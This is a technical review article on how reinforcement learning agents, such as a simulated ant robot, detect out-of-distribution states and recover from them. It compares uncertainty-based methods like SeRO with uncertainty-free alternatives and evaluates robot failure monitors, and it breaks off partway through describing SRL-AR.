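# Bringing reinforcement learning agents back from out-of-distribution states, with and without uncertainty estimates

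## What an unfamiliar state is and what recovery requires

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It can perform very well in situations like those it practised in but behave erratically elsewhere. Out-of-distribution recovery is the problem of returning the agent from an unfamiliar situation to a familiar one so that it can resume its job. The problem comes up mostly in robotics, where a machine can slip, fall over or drop what it was carrying.

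*SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) proposed rewarding a stranded robot for reaching states where its uncertainty is low, and four simple simulated robots learned to get up again this way. In *LaMOuR* (2025), three of the same researchers, Kim, Seo and Kim, found that this method failed with a simulated humanoid and with a two-armed robot facing a fallen chair. They attributed the failures to poor uncertainty estimates and had a language model write the reward instead.

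### A robot that has never been on its back

A standard test robot in this field is the simulated four-legged walker documented in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*. It has a torso and four legs of two parts each. At every time step, the agent receives the *state*, here a list of 105 numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses an *action*, which consists of eight torques, one for each hinge. The simulator then moves the robot and returns a *reward*. According to the documentation, the reward includes a fixed amount for every step in which the ant counts as "healthy" and a further amount for moving forward. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

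The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions. In the notation of Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, it is π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

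$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so the ant can learn to give up a little speed now to avoid falling later. If episodes have a definite end, γ can also equal 1, which makes the return the plain sum of the rewards.

Suppose the ant has learned to walk well but has never turned over, and someone it could not see walks into it and knocks it onto its back. The policy still produces eight torques at every step, but its training provides no evidence about whether they are useful in that position.

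### In-distribution is not the same as valid

An *in-distribution state* lies within the range of states that the agent met in training or that its dataset contains, and an *out-of-distribution (OOD) state* lies outside that range. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning has no ground-truth labels for which side a state falls on. Wibowo and colleagues also use "OOD" more broadly, for any mismatch between training and deployment conditions. A change of starting state is one of the five sources of mismatch they list. Other sources could include a new camera, different floor friction or a compressed version of the policy network.

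Which states are unfamiliar to an agent can depend on when its training episodes end. By default, the ant environment in the research library MushroomRL ends an episode when the torso's height leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*). This rule ignores posture, so an ant could spend part of its training upside down. For *SeRO*, Kim and colleagues changed the environment to end an episode once the torso tilts past a limit. Their ant never lies on its back during training, so that pose is out-of-distribution.

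A *valid state* is one from which the original policy, trained for the task before the mishap, can do that task. The term comes from *LaMOuR*. Valid and in-distribution states overlap heavily, but a state can be either one without being the other.

A state can be unfamiliar and still valid, and its novelty alone is a poor guide to whether a policy will fail in it. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a robot-arm policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. With no further training, it succeeded in 94.92% of trials under altered lighting and 94.05% with altered background textures, but only 60.77% when the arm started from an altered position. These altered tasks come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with seven kinds of change, in which a shifted starting position disrupts the arm's path planning and final positioning. A different policy, in *Training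 Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), was also most sensitive to the robot's initial state, which lowered its performance by 36.5 percentage points. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so these numbers can't establish whether changes in posture are inherently more dangerous than changes in lighting.

Conversely, a familiar state can be bad. Under the tilt rule, many of the ant's early training episodes presumably ended in a fall. Just before each fall, the ant was leaning hard and toppling but still within the limit. The training data includes such states, perhaps many of them, but the ant may be unable to recover from them. An agent that aims only to return to familiar states could settle in one of these.

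Validity is also a matter of degree. In the chair-pushing task of *LaMOuR*, the original policy succeeded in only 82% of attempts from states that Kim and colleagues count as valid. A usable definition needs a minimum success rate and a number of attempts over which to measure it.

### Why the policy fails where it never trained

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Each update compares the current estimate with the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) observes that these updates happen only at states in the data. The network still outputs a value at any other state, but that value is a by-product of fitting the network elsewhere. *XQCfD* (2026) calls a neural network's predictions outside its data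 "undefined" and adds that a policy there may be far from uniform over the possible actions. The overturned ant may therefore keep repeating one useless movement rather than flail at random.

Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unusual state, where the next action is a little worse. How fast they grow depends partly on the physics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses this growth through stability, the sensitivity of a system to small disturbances. If every step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, one millimetre becomes about 117 millimetres after 50 steps, whereas a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.005 millimetres.

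Even a naturally stable robot can be vulnerable to this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove it in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* by constructing stable systems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from an expert's demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and a policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. With discrete actions, such as moves on a chessboard, the growth is at most polynomial.

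This worst case applies to learning from fixed data, including *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent has a dataset and no further interaction. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem. In the experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors mattered much only at the smallest dataset size, 100 demonstrations. The ant learned by acting, so it has already practised in many of the states its own mistakes lead to, and its trouble starts in states outside that practice.

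In *SeRO*, Kim and colleagues measured how badly agents perform in unfamiliar states. They trained four simulated robots for one million steps each with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then placed the agents, without retraining, in poses excluded from training and averaged the return over 100 episodes and five random seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

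| Robot | Unseen pose | Return in training conditions | Return in unseen pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | upside down | 11,896 ± 592 | −635 ± 112 |
| Hopper | lying on the floor | 3,411 ± 147 | 758 ± 366 |
| Walker2D | lying on the floor | 4,070 ± 433 | 576 ± 528 |
| Ant | upside down | 5,555 ± 866 | 0.86 ± 8.49 |

HalfCheetah and Ant fail completely. Hopper and Walker2D keep some return, but we can't tell from the averages whether they sometimes stood up or only collected reward while on the floor. The researchers tested one kind of pose per robot, chosen so that the robot could physically get out of it. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can fail completely in such a state, but it doesn't measure how often a working robot ends up in one.

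### Covering, avoiding, recovering

Engineers can respond to this in three ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One approach is to widen training until fewer states are unfamiliar. *Domain randomization*, which Wibowo and colleagues list among the robustness methods, varies visual or physical parameters during training. An ant trained on floors with many different frictions will slip less, but it won't learn what to do on its back unless some episodes also start that way. Adding such episodes is probably worthwhile for a mishap as predictable as a fall, and this is a fair objection to treating recovery as a separate problem at all. But it only works for mishaps that somebody anticipated. Ten coarse settings for each of the 105 numbers describing the ant give 10^105 combinations. Most are physically impossible, but no training run will visit more than a small fraction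 of the rest.

Another approach is to keep the agent away from unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning (PessORL), lowers the learned value of states missing from the dataset and raises the value of states in it, so that the policy prefers familiar states. This helps when the agent's own actions would have led it to an unfamiliar state, but not when an outside disturbance puts it there, such as a person walking into the ant.

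Li and colleagues claim that PessORL can help an agent recover from unfamiliar states as well as avoid them. But their theorem only shows that, with a strong enough penalty, unfamiliar states have a lower average value than familiar ones. To recover, the ant needs values that rise along the particular sequence of kicks that turns it over, and Li and colleagues note that a fixed dataset contains no rewards for states outside it.

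*Recovery* is needed when the other two approaches have failed. The agent must return from an OOD state to a valid one and then resume its original task. An ant that rights itself but can no longer walk has not recovered. The three approaches are complementary, since even a robot that seldom falls benefits from being able to get up.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that could tell how unfamiliar a state is would know when it needs to recover and roughly which way to go. This is why researchers are interested in uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, so more data cannot reduce it. If the ant walks on gravel that shifts unpredictably, the outcome of a step stays uncertain however long the ant practises, and this uncertainty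 is aleatoric. When the ant is on its back, its uncertainty is epistemic because it has never been in that position. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates how unfamiliar a state is.

A common way to estimate it is *ensemble disagreement*. An engineer trains several networks separately on the same prediction task and measures how far their answers spread. Li and colleagues train n networks to predict how the state will change after an action. Writing f_i(s, a) for the prediction of network i and f̄(s, a) for the average prediction, they compute

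$$u(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The expectation at the front averages over the actions the policy might take. Each network also outputs a standard deviation to account for randomness in the outcome itself.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar number from a single network. The engineer runs the same input x through it N times, randomly switching off some of its units on each pass, and takes the variance of the outputs:

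$$\sigma^2(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f^i(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Here f^i(x) is the output of pass i and f̄(x) is the mean over all passes. *SeRO* uses this estimate, which takes less computation than an ensemble because it doesn't need several networks.

Four predictions of the ant's forward speed after one action might be 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.49 while it walks upright. Their mean is 0.50 and the squared differences from it add up to 0.0006, so the variance is a quarter of that, 0.00015. With the ant on its back, the predictions might be 0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.3 and the squared differences add up to 0.74, so the variance is 0.185, more than a thousand times larger. The variance is calculated the same way whether the predictions come from four networks or from four passes through one.

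Both formulas measure how much the predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. If the four predictions for the overturned ant had been 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79, the variance would be 0.00005, lower than for ordinary walking, even if the true speed were zero. Networks with similar designs and the same training data can be wrong in the same way.

### What has to happen for the ant to walk again

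Recovery first requires a way to detect that the ant is in trouble, preferably one that can distinguish an unfamiliar but harmless state from one in which the policy is useless. The ant then needs a *recovery reward*, a signal that improves as it gets closer to a valid state. The walking reward is an unreliable guide because the ant can earn some of it by sliding along on its back. Training on the recovery reward takes many attempts, in a simulator or on hardware that can survive them. While the ant learns to roll over, the same network must retain the ability to walk. One safeguard is *policy consolidation*, which penalises departures from the original policy where that policy is reliable. Finally, somebody has to test whether the ant gets up and then walks as well as before, starting from more poses than the one it practised.

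A method may do one of these jobs and assume another is already done. *LaMOuR* (Kim et al.), for example, explicitly assumes that the agent already knows it is in an OOD state.

Given that separation, *uncertainty-free recovery* means only that the signal guiding the agent back is not an estimate of the model's own uncertainty. A robot can use ensemble disagreement to detect an unfamiliar state, then switch to a reward based on the tilt of its torso, and its recovery still counts as uncertainty-free. The term does not imply that the agent is certain or that its environment is predictable. The signal can still depend on prior knowledge, since a person or a language model had to specify that the ant should be upright.

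## Detecting that recovery is needed

An overturned ant robot needs to behave differently from a walking one, so it needs a rule for when to switch behaviours. Usually, a detector computes a score at every time step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold c. The score should be higher in unfamiliar states. A lower c catches more OOD states but causes more false alarms in familiar ones.

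False alarms can outnumber real ones because OOD states are rare. Suppose 1% of the states the ant meets are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 states, the detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD states and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900, so only about 16% of its alarms are real. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 70%, about 59% of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 30 of the 100 OOD states. The better choice depends on how much harm an unnecessary recovery does compared with a missed fall.

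### Uncertainty as the score

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to build such a detector for reinforcement learning. Their score U is the epistemic uncertainty in the value estimate Q(s, a). They set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean uncertainty in the training data:

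$$c = \bar U + \sigma(U)$$

If the training uncertainties were normally distributed, about 16% of familiar states would exceed this threshold. If 1% of states were OOD, only about 6% of alarms would then be correct, even if the detector caught every OOD state.

The researchers tested the method on a small grid with two rooms, where the agent walks to a goal, and on LunarLander, where it lands a rocket on a pad. After training, they moved the start and goal, or the pad, further and further from the training positions. They measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of OOD states caught). Ensembles of ten output heads on shared layers scored between 0.674 and 0.958 on the grid, and the best one scored 0.903 on LunarLander. A form of Monte Carlo dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280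 and 0.484 on LunarLander.

The labels in this test are rough, since every state from a shifted environment counts as OOD. At the smallest shift on the grid, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occur in training. About 64% of the "OOD" episodes therefore begin with a combination the agent could have seen before, and some of the detector's apparent misses may be correct. F1 also depends on how common OOD states are in the test. The detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms would have an F1 of 0.95 if half the states were OOD, but only 0.28 if 1% were.

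Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared uncertainty estimators for PPO, a popular algorithm that updates its policy only on data collected by the latest version of that policy. Their two scores were the standard deviation of several value estimates for the same state and the average standard deviation of the proposed actions. They set no threshold and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random OOD state scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't give the false alarm rate at any threshold.

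The tests covered four simulated robots with altered physics, such as different gravity or friction, and four Atari games with levels the agent had not reached. Masksembles, which applies a small fixed set of partly overlapping masks to one network, had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.88. Value uncertainty from dropout scored 0.40 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 0.31 on Ant, all worse than guessing. Ensembles, which had worked well for Sedlmeier and colleagues, scored 0.17 on Ant by the same measure. They also barely learned the task, with a return of 989 compared with 5,190 for ordinary PPO. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that training all the networks on shared data doesn't suit PPO. An estimator that works with one learning algorithm may therefore fail with another.

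They also found that the ant's value uncertainty was substantial at the start of an episode, while the ant was still off the floor. The agent has experienced this moment in every training episode, so an alarm at that point would be false.

### Predicting what should happen next

A detector can also check whether the agent's last transition from one state to the next was normal. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct each new state given the previous one. A large reconstruction error suggests that the agent rarely or never met this transition in training. The detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach a threshold.

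The researchers set the threshold by running the agent in its training environment, sorting the errors from smallest to largest and taking the value a fraction δ of the way up the list. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. But the list contains only errors from familiar transitions, so the method can control how often those transitions trigger alarms but can't guarantee a detection rate, which depends on errors in OOD transitions.

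Guaranteeing a high detection rate would also cause many false alarms. For 95% detection, δ is 0.05, which puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of familiar errors. Each network's error falls below that value about 5% of the time, so at least one of the five does so in at most 25% of familiar transitions. The remaining 75% or more would trigger an alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. They report AUC rather than the detection rate at a chosen δ, so their experiments don't test the guarantee.

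The AUCs are still informative because the researchers tested unfamiliar states separately from changed physics. They compared their detector with several others, including a dropout version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' method.

| Environment | Unfamiliar states: transition detector | Unfamiliar states: dropout | Changed physics: transition detector | Changed physics: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
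| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.669 |

The two methods are close on unfamiliar states, with dropout slightly ahead on Pendulum. On Ant, dropout falls below chance only when the physics changes, as it did for Bykovets and colleagues. Part of its poor record may therefore come from tests that changed the environment rather than the robot's state. That can't fully explain it, because dropout also did badly on Sedlmeier and colleagues' LunarLander, where the pad's position is part of the state. The results on unfamiliar states matter more for a fallen robot, but they are probably optimistic because Prashant and colleagues compared frequently visited states with rarely seen ones and left out the harder cases in between.

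### Consecutive steps are not independent evidence

Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out false alarms caused by brief noise but does little against a persistent error. The ant's posture barely changes from one step to the next, so the same networks evaluate almost the same input, and a harmless but odd pose that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000. If the three scores were identical, the rate would still be 5%.

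The same dependence makes test sets look larger than they are. Bykovets and colleagues ran each simulated robot for 100 steps in each of 50 altered environments, which gives 5,000 states per robot but only 50 separate disturbances.

Calibrating on whole episodes is better. *Conformal prediction*, which sets thresholds from past examples, can do this using the highest score in each successful episode. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the largest of these maxima from 19 successful episodes as its threshold. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 episodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one triggers any false alarms is at most 1 in 20. This holds however the steps within an episode depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist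 Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses the 0.9 quantile of the maxima, which detects more failures but raises more false alarms.

This bound covers only false alarms, and it no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. As Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed episodes.

### How well recent monitors work

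Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large pretrained robot policies that map images and an instruction to actions. Monitors for these policies usually detect that a task is failing rather than that a state is unfamiliar. Task failure is arguably the better signal for recovery, since an unfamiliar state can still be valid.

Agia shows how much a detector's accuracy depends on what it measures, using tests of a robot policy that closes boxes. The policy succeeded in 41% of trials with boxes unlike those in its training data. Three detectors that measured how different the robot's observations looked from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful trial. Another detector, which checked whether the policy kept changing its plan from one moment to the next, caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes.

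A robot can also fail while following a steady plan, for example by stalling. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the plan-consistency detector caught only 44% of all failures. Agia's full system, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot. This raised detection to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With only 10 failures, this result is still compatible with a true detection rate of 70%.

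A newer and larger comparison gives less encouraging results. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 600 simulated episodes of the VLA π0.5, half of them failures. Their monitor uses the policy's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains, then compares this with the normal schedule. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the same kind of activations, using both failed and successful episodes. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had caught by different points in the episode, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

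| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Some failures begin late, so the low early figures are not all missed detections. But even the best monitor misses nearly a quarter of failures by the end of the episode, when recovery may achieve little. Half the episodes are failures, which makes any alarm more likely to be correct. If one episode in 20 failed, only about 40% of the progress probe's alarms would be correct. On a physical arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 for the probe, but their figures for the six tasks average 0.72 and range from 0.92 for moving a bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans.

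A monitor's performance also varies with the policy. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained a monitor with labels for individual time steps and tested it on seven new tasks. The better version of this monitor had an AUC of 0.905 for the VLA π0, but no monitor in the paper's comparison exceeded 0.677 for another VLA, OpenVLA.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026), like Sentinel, combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one fires. This helps when they catch different failures, but their false alarms can add up. If each detector raises false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, the two together could raise them in up to 10%.

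### Deciding when recovery is over

In *SAFE*, an alarm either stops the robot or brings in a human, so the monitor isn't needed after that. An agent that recovers by itself also needs a test for when to return control to the original policy.

If the exit test fires too early, the walking policy takes over while the ant is still half turned and may tip it back. The alarm then goes off again, and the ant can alternate between the two behaviours without completing either. If the test fires too late, an ant that could already walk wastes time under the recovery policy. During training, the ant can also keep receiving the recovery reward while it stands still.

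Engineers can reduce switching in and out of recovery by using two thresholds. For a score between 0 and 1, recovery might begin above 0.8 and end only after the score has stayed below 0.3 for 20 steps. The gap prevents small fluctuations from changing the behaviour, but it delays the exit. The exit test should check more than familiarity, because a toppling ant can be in a familiar state. A torso that is upright and nearly still is better evidence of a valid state, and engineers can check this by running the original policy from such states.

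Some tests that detect when recovery is needed can't also detect when it is complete. Agia's plan-consistency score is a running total of non-negative amounts, so once it passes the threshold, it stays above it. The progress probe's score can also stay elevated after a successful recovery. Suppose a task normally takes 200 steps and recovery adds 50. At step 150, the robot is back on course with half the task left, when only a quarter should remain. The score is 0.25, and it stays there until the task is finished, even if nothing else goes wrong. Both monitors would need a reset after recovery.

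Ma and colleagues come closer to testing how well a monitor detects both when a robot goes wrong and when it returns to normal. They label both times when the robot goes wrong but later completes its task. However, their AUC pools all the steps, so it doesn't show how accurately the monitor detects the return. They don't use the monitor to trigger recovery, which they leave for future work.

*SeRO* and *LaMOuR* largely bypass the problem of detecting when recovery is needed. *SeRO* has an uncertainty threshold, but its main experiment, like *LaMOuR*, assumes the agent is already known to be OOD. Replacing the uncertainty reward, as *LaMOuR* does, therefore doesn't solve detection. A tilt sensor could trigger recovery after a fall, but it would miss a problem that leaves the torso level, such as a jammed leg.

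## Using uncertainty as the reward for returning

Once the ant is known to be on its back, it still needs a reward that teaches it to get up. Kim and colleagues argue in *SeRO* that if engineers write such rewards by hand, for instance by rewarding an upright torso, every robot and every mishap needs a separate one, designed by someone who understands that situation. They wanted one reward for all of them, so they based it on the agent's own uncertainty, which doesn't require anyone to specify what "upright" means.

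### From dropout variance to a distance

SeRO extends soft actor-critic, whose policy network begins with an encoder that turns the state into n numbers called features. Two further networks turn the features into the mean and spread of the action distribution. SeRO applies Monte Carlo dropout to the encoder, which gives a separate variance for each feature.

The features may have very different scales, so SeRO divides each variance σ_i by the largest value recorded for that feature:

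$$u_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i^{\max}}$$

It then takes a weighted average of these normalised values, using each value as its own weight. The result is the *uncertainty distance*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands in for how far the state lies from the training states:

$$d^u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^u = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i}$$

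Suppose three features have normalised uncertainties of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing the sum of their squares, 0.83, by their sum, 1.1, gives an uncertainty distance of about 0.75, whereas a plain mean would be 0.37. Kim and colleagues wanted the larger number so that low uncertainty in some features would not hide high uncertainty in another. For example, an overturned ant may have ordinary joint angles and look strange only in the features that depend on its orientation.

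This protection weakens as the number of features grows. With one feature at 0.9 and 99 at 0.1, the uncertainty distance is 0.17, not much above the plain mean of 0.11. The weighting can also increase the distance when features become less uncertain. If the two small values in the three-feature example fell to 0, the distance would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

The reward for moving from state s_t to state s_{t+1} is the negative of the new state's distance:

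$$r^u_t = -d^u_{t+1}$$

The agent receives this reward, multiplied by a coefficient λ, only while it is OOD. Once it returns to an in-distribution state, it receives the ordinary task reward. With λ = 1, an ant whose inverted pose has a distance of 0.8 gets −0.8 for every step it stays in that pose, and −0.5 for reaching a position on its side with a distance of 0.5. Because the reward is never positive, the ant gains nothing by staying OOD.

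The distance may not fall steadily as the ant gets up. The ant could have to spend ten steps in an even stranger pose, with a distance of 0.9. The added penalty is small in the long run, since staying at 0.8 indefinitely gives a total discounted penalty of 80 at γ = 0.99. But the ant has to find this route by exploration before it can learn that the route is worth taking.

SeRO calculates the distance with a frozen copy of the original policy. If it used the network being retrained instead, that network's uncertainty about the inverted pose would probably fall with repeated exposure, and the reward would improve while the ant was still on its back.

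### When a state exceeds the recorded maximum

If a feature's variance exceeds its recorded maximum, the new value becomes the maximum, so the feature's normalised uncertainty is exactly 1 whether the new value is 1% higher than the old maximum or ten times as large. An ant that kept exceeding the maximum in every feature would receive a reward of −1 each time, with no indication of which pose was worse.

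The update also changes the scale for every other state. If all the maxima doubled, a state's distance would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, although neither the state nor the network had changed. SeRO keeps distances in its replay buffer, the stored experience it trains on. Unless it recalculates them, old and new entries would be on different scales.

Kim and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether the maxima keep changing after the agent becomes OOD. They describe the updates as happening during "training", a word they otherwise use for the stage before then. They also say that every normalised value is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1. In unfamiliar states, this is true only if the updates continue during retraining or something caps the values. With frozen maxima and no cap, an overturned ant whose variances were three times the maxima would have a distance of 3.

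### Retaining the original skill

To keep the ant able to walk while it learns to roll over, SeRO uses its own form of policy consolidation, called *uncertainty-aware policy consolidation*:

$$L_{\text{con}} = (1-d^u_t)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{org}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here π is the policy being retrained and π_org is the frozen original. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies assign the same probability to every action and grows as they differ. The factor in front weights the penalty, making it strong in familiar states and weak in unfamiliar ones. At a distance of 0.1 the weight is 0.9, and at 0.75 it is 0.25. If the distance could reach 3, the weight would be −2, and the penalty would become a bonus for departing from the original policy.

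Retraining adjusts the policy to minimise the following quantity, where Q is the learned value function:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t) + L_{\text{con}}\right]$$

The first term is part of ordinary soft actor-critic and keeps the actions varied, with α controlling how much. The second favours actions with high estimated value. Since the recovery reward feeds into Q, the uncertainty distance enters this objective twice, and one bad estimate can do damage in both places. If the dropout passes happen to agree about the overturned ant, its distance is close to 0. The ant then loses almost nothing by staying where it is, and the consolidation penalty pulls it towards walking movements that don't work there. In *LaMOuR*, Kim and colleagues replace the uncertainty weight with a yes-or-no test written by a language model.

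### Results on four simulated robots

Kim and colleagues tested SeRO on the same four robots and unseen poses they had used to measure how badly agents do without retraining. After one million steps of ordinary training, they retrained each robot from its fallen pose with five random seeds and evaluated it over five episodes every 5,000 steps.

In the learning curves for retraining, reward earned in OOD states counts as zero. A high return therefore means that the robot got up and went back to its task, rather than collecting task reward on the floor.

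They compared SeRO with two ways of retraining an ordinary soft actor-critic agent:

- **SAC-env** receives the task reward everywhere, including in OOD states. It failed to recover in all four environments. Kim and colleagues found that it settled for doing the task as best it could from the fallen pose. The ant, for example, moved along without turning over. Turning over would have paid better eventually, but small changes to the ant's behaviour brought more reward from sliding.
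- **SAC-zero** receives nothing in OOD states and the task reward elsewhere. It has a good reason to get up, but it can't discover this until it reaches an in-distribution state by chance. If random movements righted a robot in one episode out of 1,000, the agent would wait about a million steps for its first useful example. HalfCheetah never got back this way, and SAC-zero did not restore the original performance on the other robots either.

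SeRO recovered on all four robots, and its average return climbed back to about the level it had reached before the fall. On HalfCheetah, it succeeded with every seed. The robots found their own ways to get up. HalfCheetah shook its legs to build up rotation, hit the floor and tumbled over, forwards or backwards. Walker2D raised its upper body, put one knee down and pushed itself up. The ant struck the floor with its legs and used the momentum to flip.

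These results show that the uncertainty distance contained useful information about how to return, at least for these robots. They don't show how much of SeRO's advantage over SAC-zero came from the recovery reward, because SAC-zero also lacks policy consolidation. A reward for being upright would have been a harder baseline to beat, because neither existing baseline gives the agent any guidance on how to get up, and it is easy to write for these four robots.

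The team repeated the comparison in *LaMOuR* and got the same result on these robots, but SeRO failed with the humanoid and the fallen chair.

### Letting the agent decide when it is back

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues supplied the rule for switching the reward. The rule counted a state as in-distribution if it could occur in the training environment. They did this to be fair to SAC-zero, which cannot tell in-distribution states from out-of-distribution ones. But it means the method relied on knowledge of the training conditions, which it is supposed to work without.

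They therefore tested a variant called SeRO+OC, for "own criterion", which uses the uncertainty distance for the switch as well:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } d^u_t < \epsilon \\ \lambda r^u_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The variant started from the same trained agents and performed about as well as the original on all four robots. The researchers still scored it with their own rule, so the agent could not improve its results by misclassifying a fallen pose.

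This is encouraging because a poorly chosen ε would have hurt performance. If ε is too high, the agent treats the fallen pose as familiar and receives the task reward there, which is how SAC-env failed. If ε is too low, the ant keeps receiving the recovery reward after it has got up. The test was fairly easy, though, since lying upside down differs greatly from anything in training. A fixed threshold is also sensitive to the recorded maxima. If those doubled, a state at 0.6 would drop to 0.3 and could cross the threshold without the robot moving.

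### A reward based on returns

*Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recovery via Auxiliary Reward* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of SeRO's plan but replaces the uncertainty estimate. Its method, SRL-AR, rewards the agent for moving towards situations that led to high returns, so it is uncertainty-free in the sense defined earlier.

SRL-AR takes pairs of a state and an action from past experience and sorts them into K bins by the return that followed. An encoder φ turns each pair into a vector. A second network, w, receives two of these vectors and predicts whether they belong to different bins. The correct answer y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The bins with larger returns form a group B⁺, and the others form B⁻, which may include OOD situations. Training minimises

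$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(w(\phi_1,\phi_2)-y\big)^2\right] + \lambda_1\,\text{dis}(\phi^+_1,\phi^+_2) - \lambda_2\,\text{dis}(\phi^+_1,\phi^-_2)$$

The first term trains the encoder to separate different returns. The second draws high-return pairs together, and the third pushes low-return pairs away from them. More bins let the encoder distinguish returns more finely. In an ideal encoding of this kind, estimating values from the vectors introduces an error of at most one bin's width, which would be 600 if ten bins covered returns from 0 to 6,000.

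The recovery reward compares the distances to the two groups:

$$r^{\text{aux}} = \alpha\,\frac{\text{dis}(\phi(s_t,a_t),B^-)}{\text{dis}(\phi(s_t,a_t),B^+)}$$

Here α is a scaling coefficient. An ant at distance 2 from the low-return group and 4 from the high-return group receives 0.5α. If it moves to a point at distance 3 from both, it receives α.

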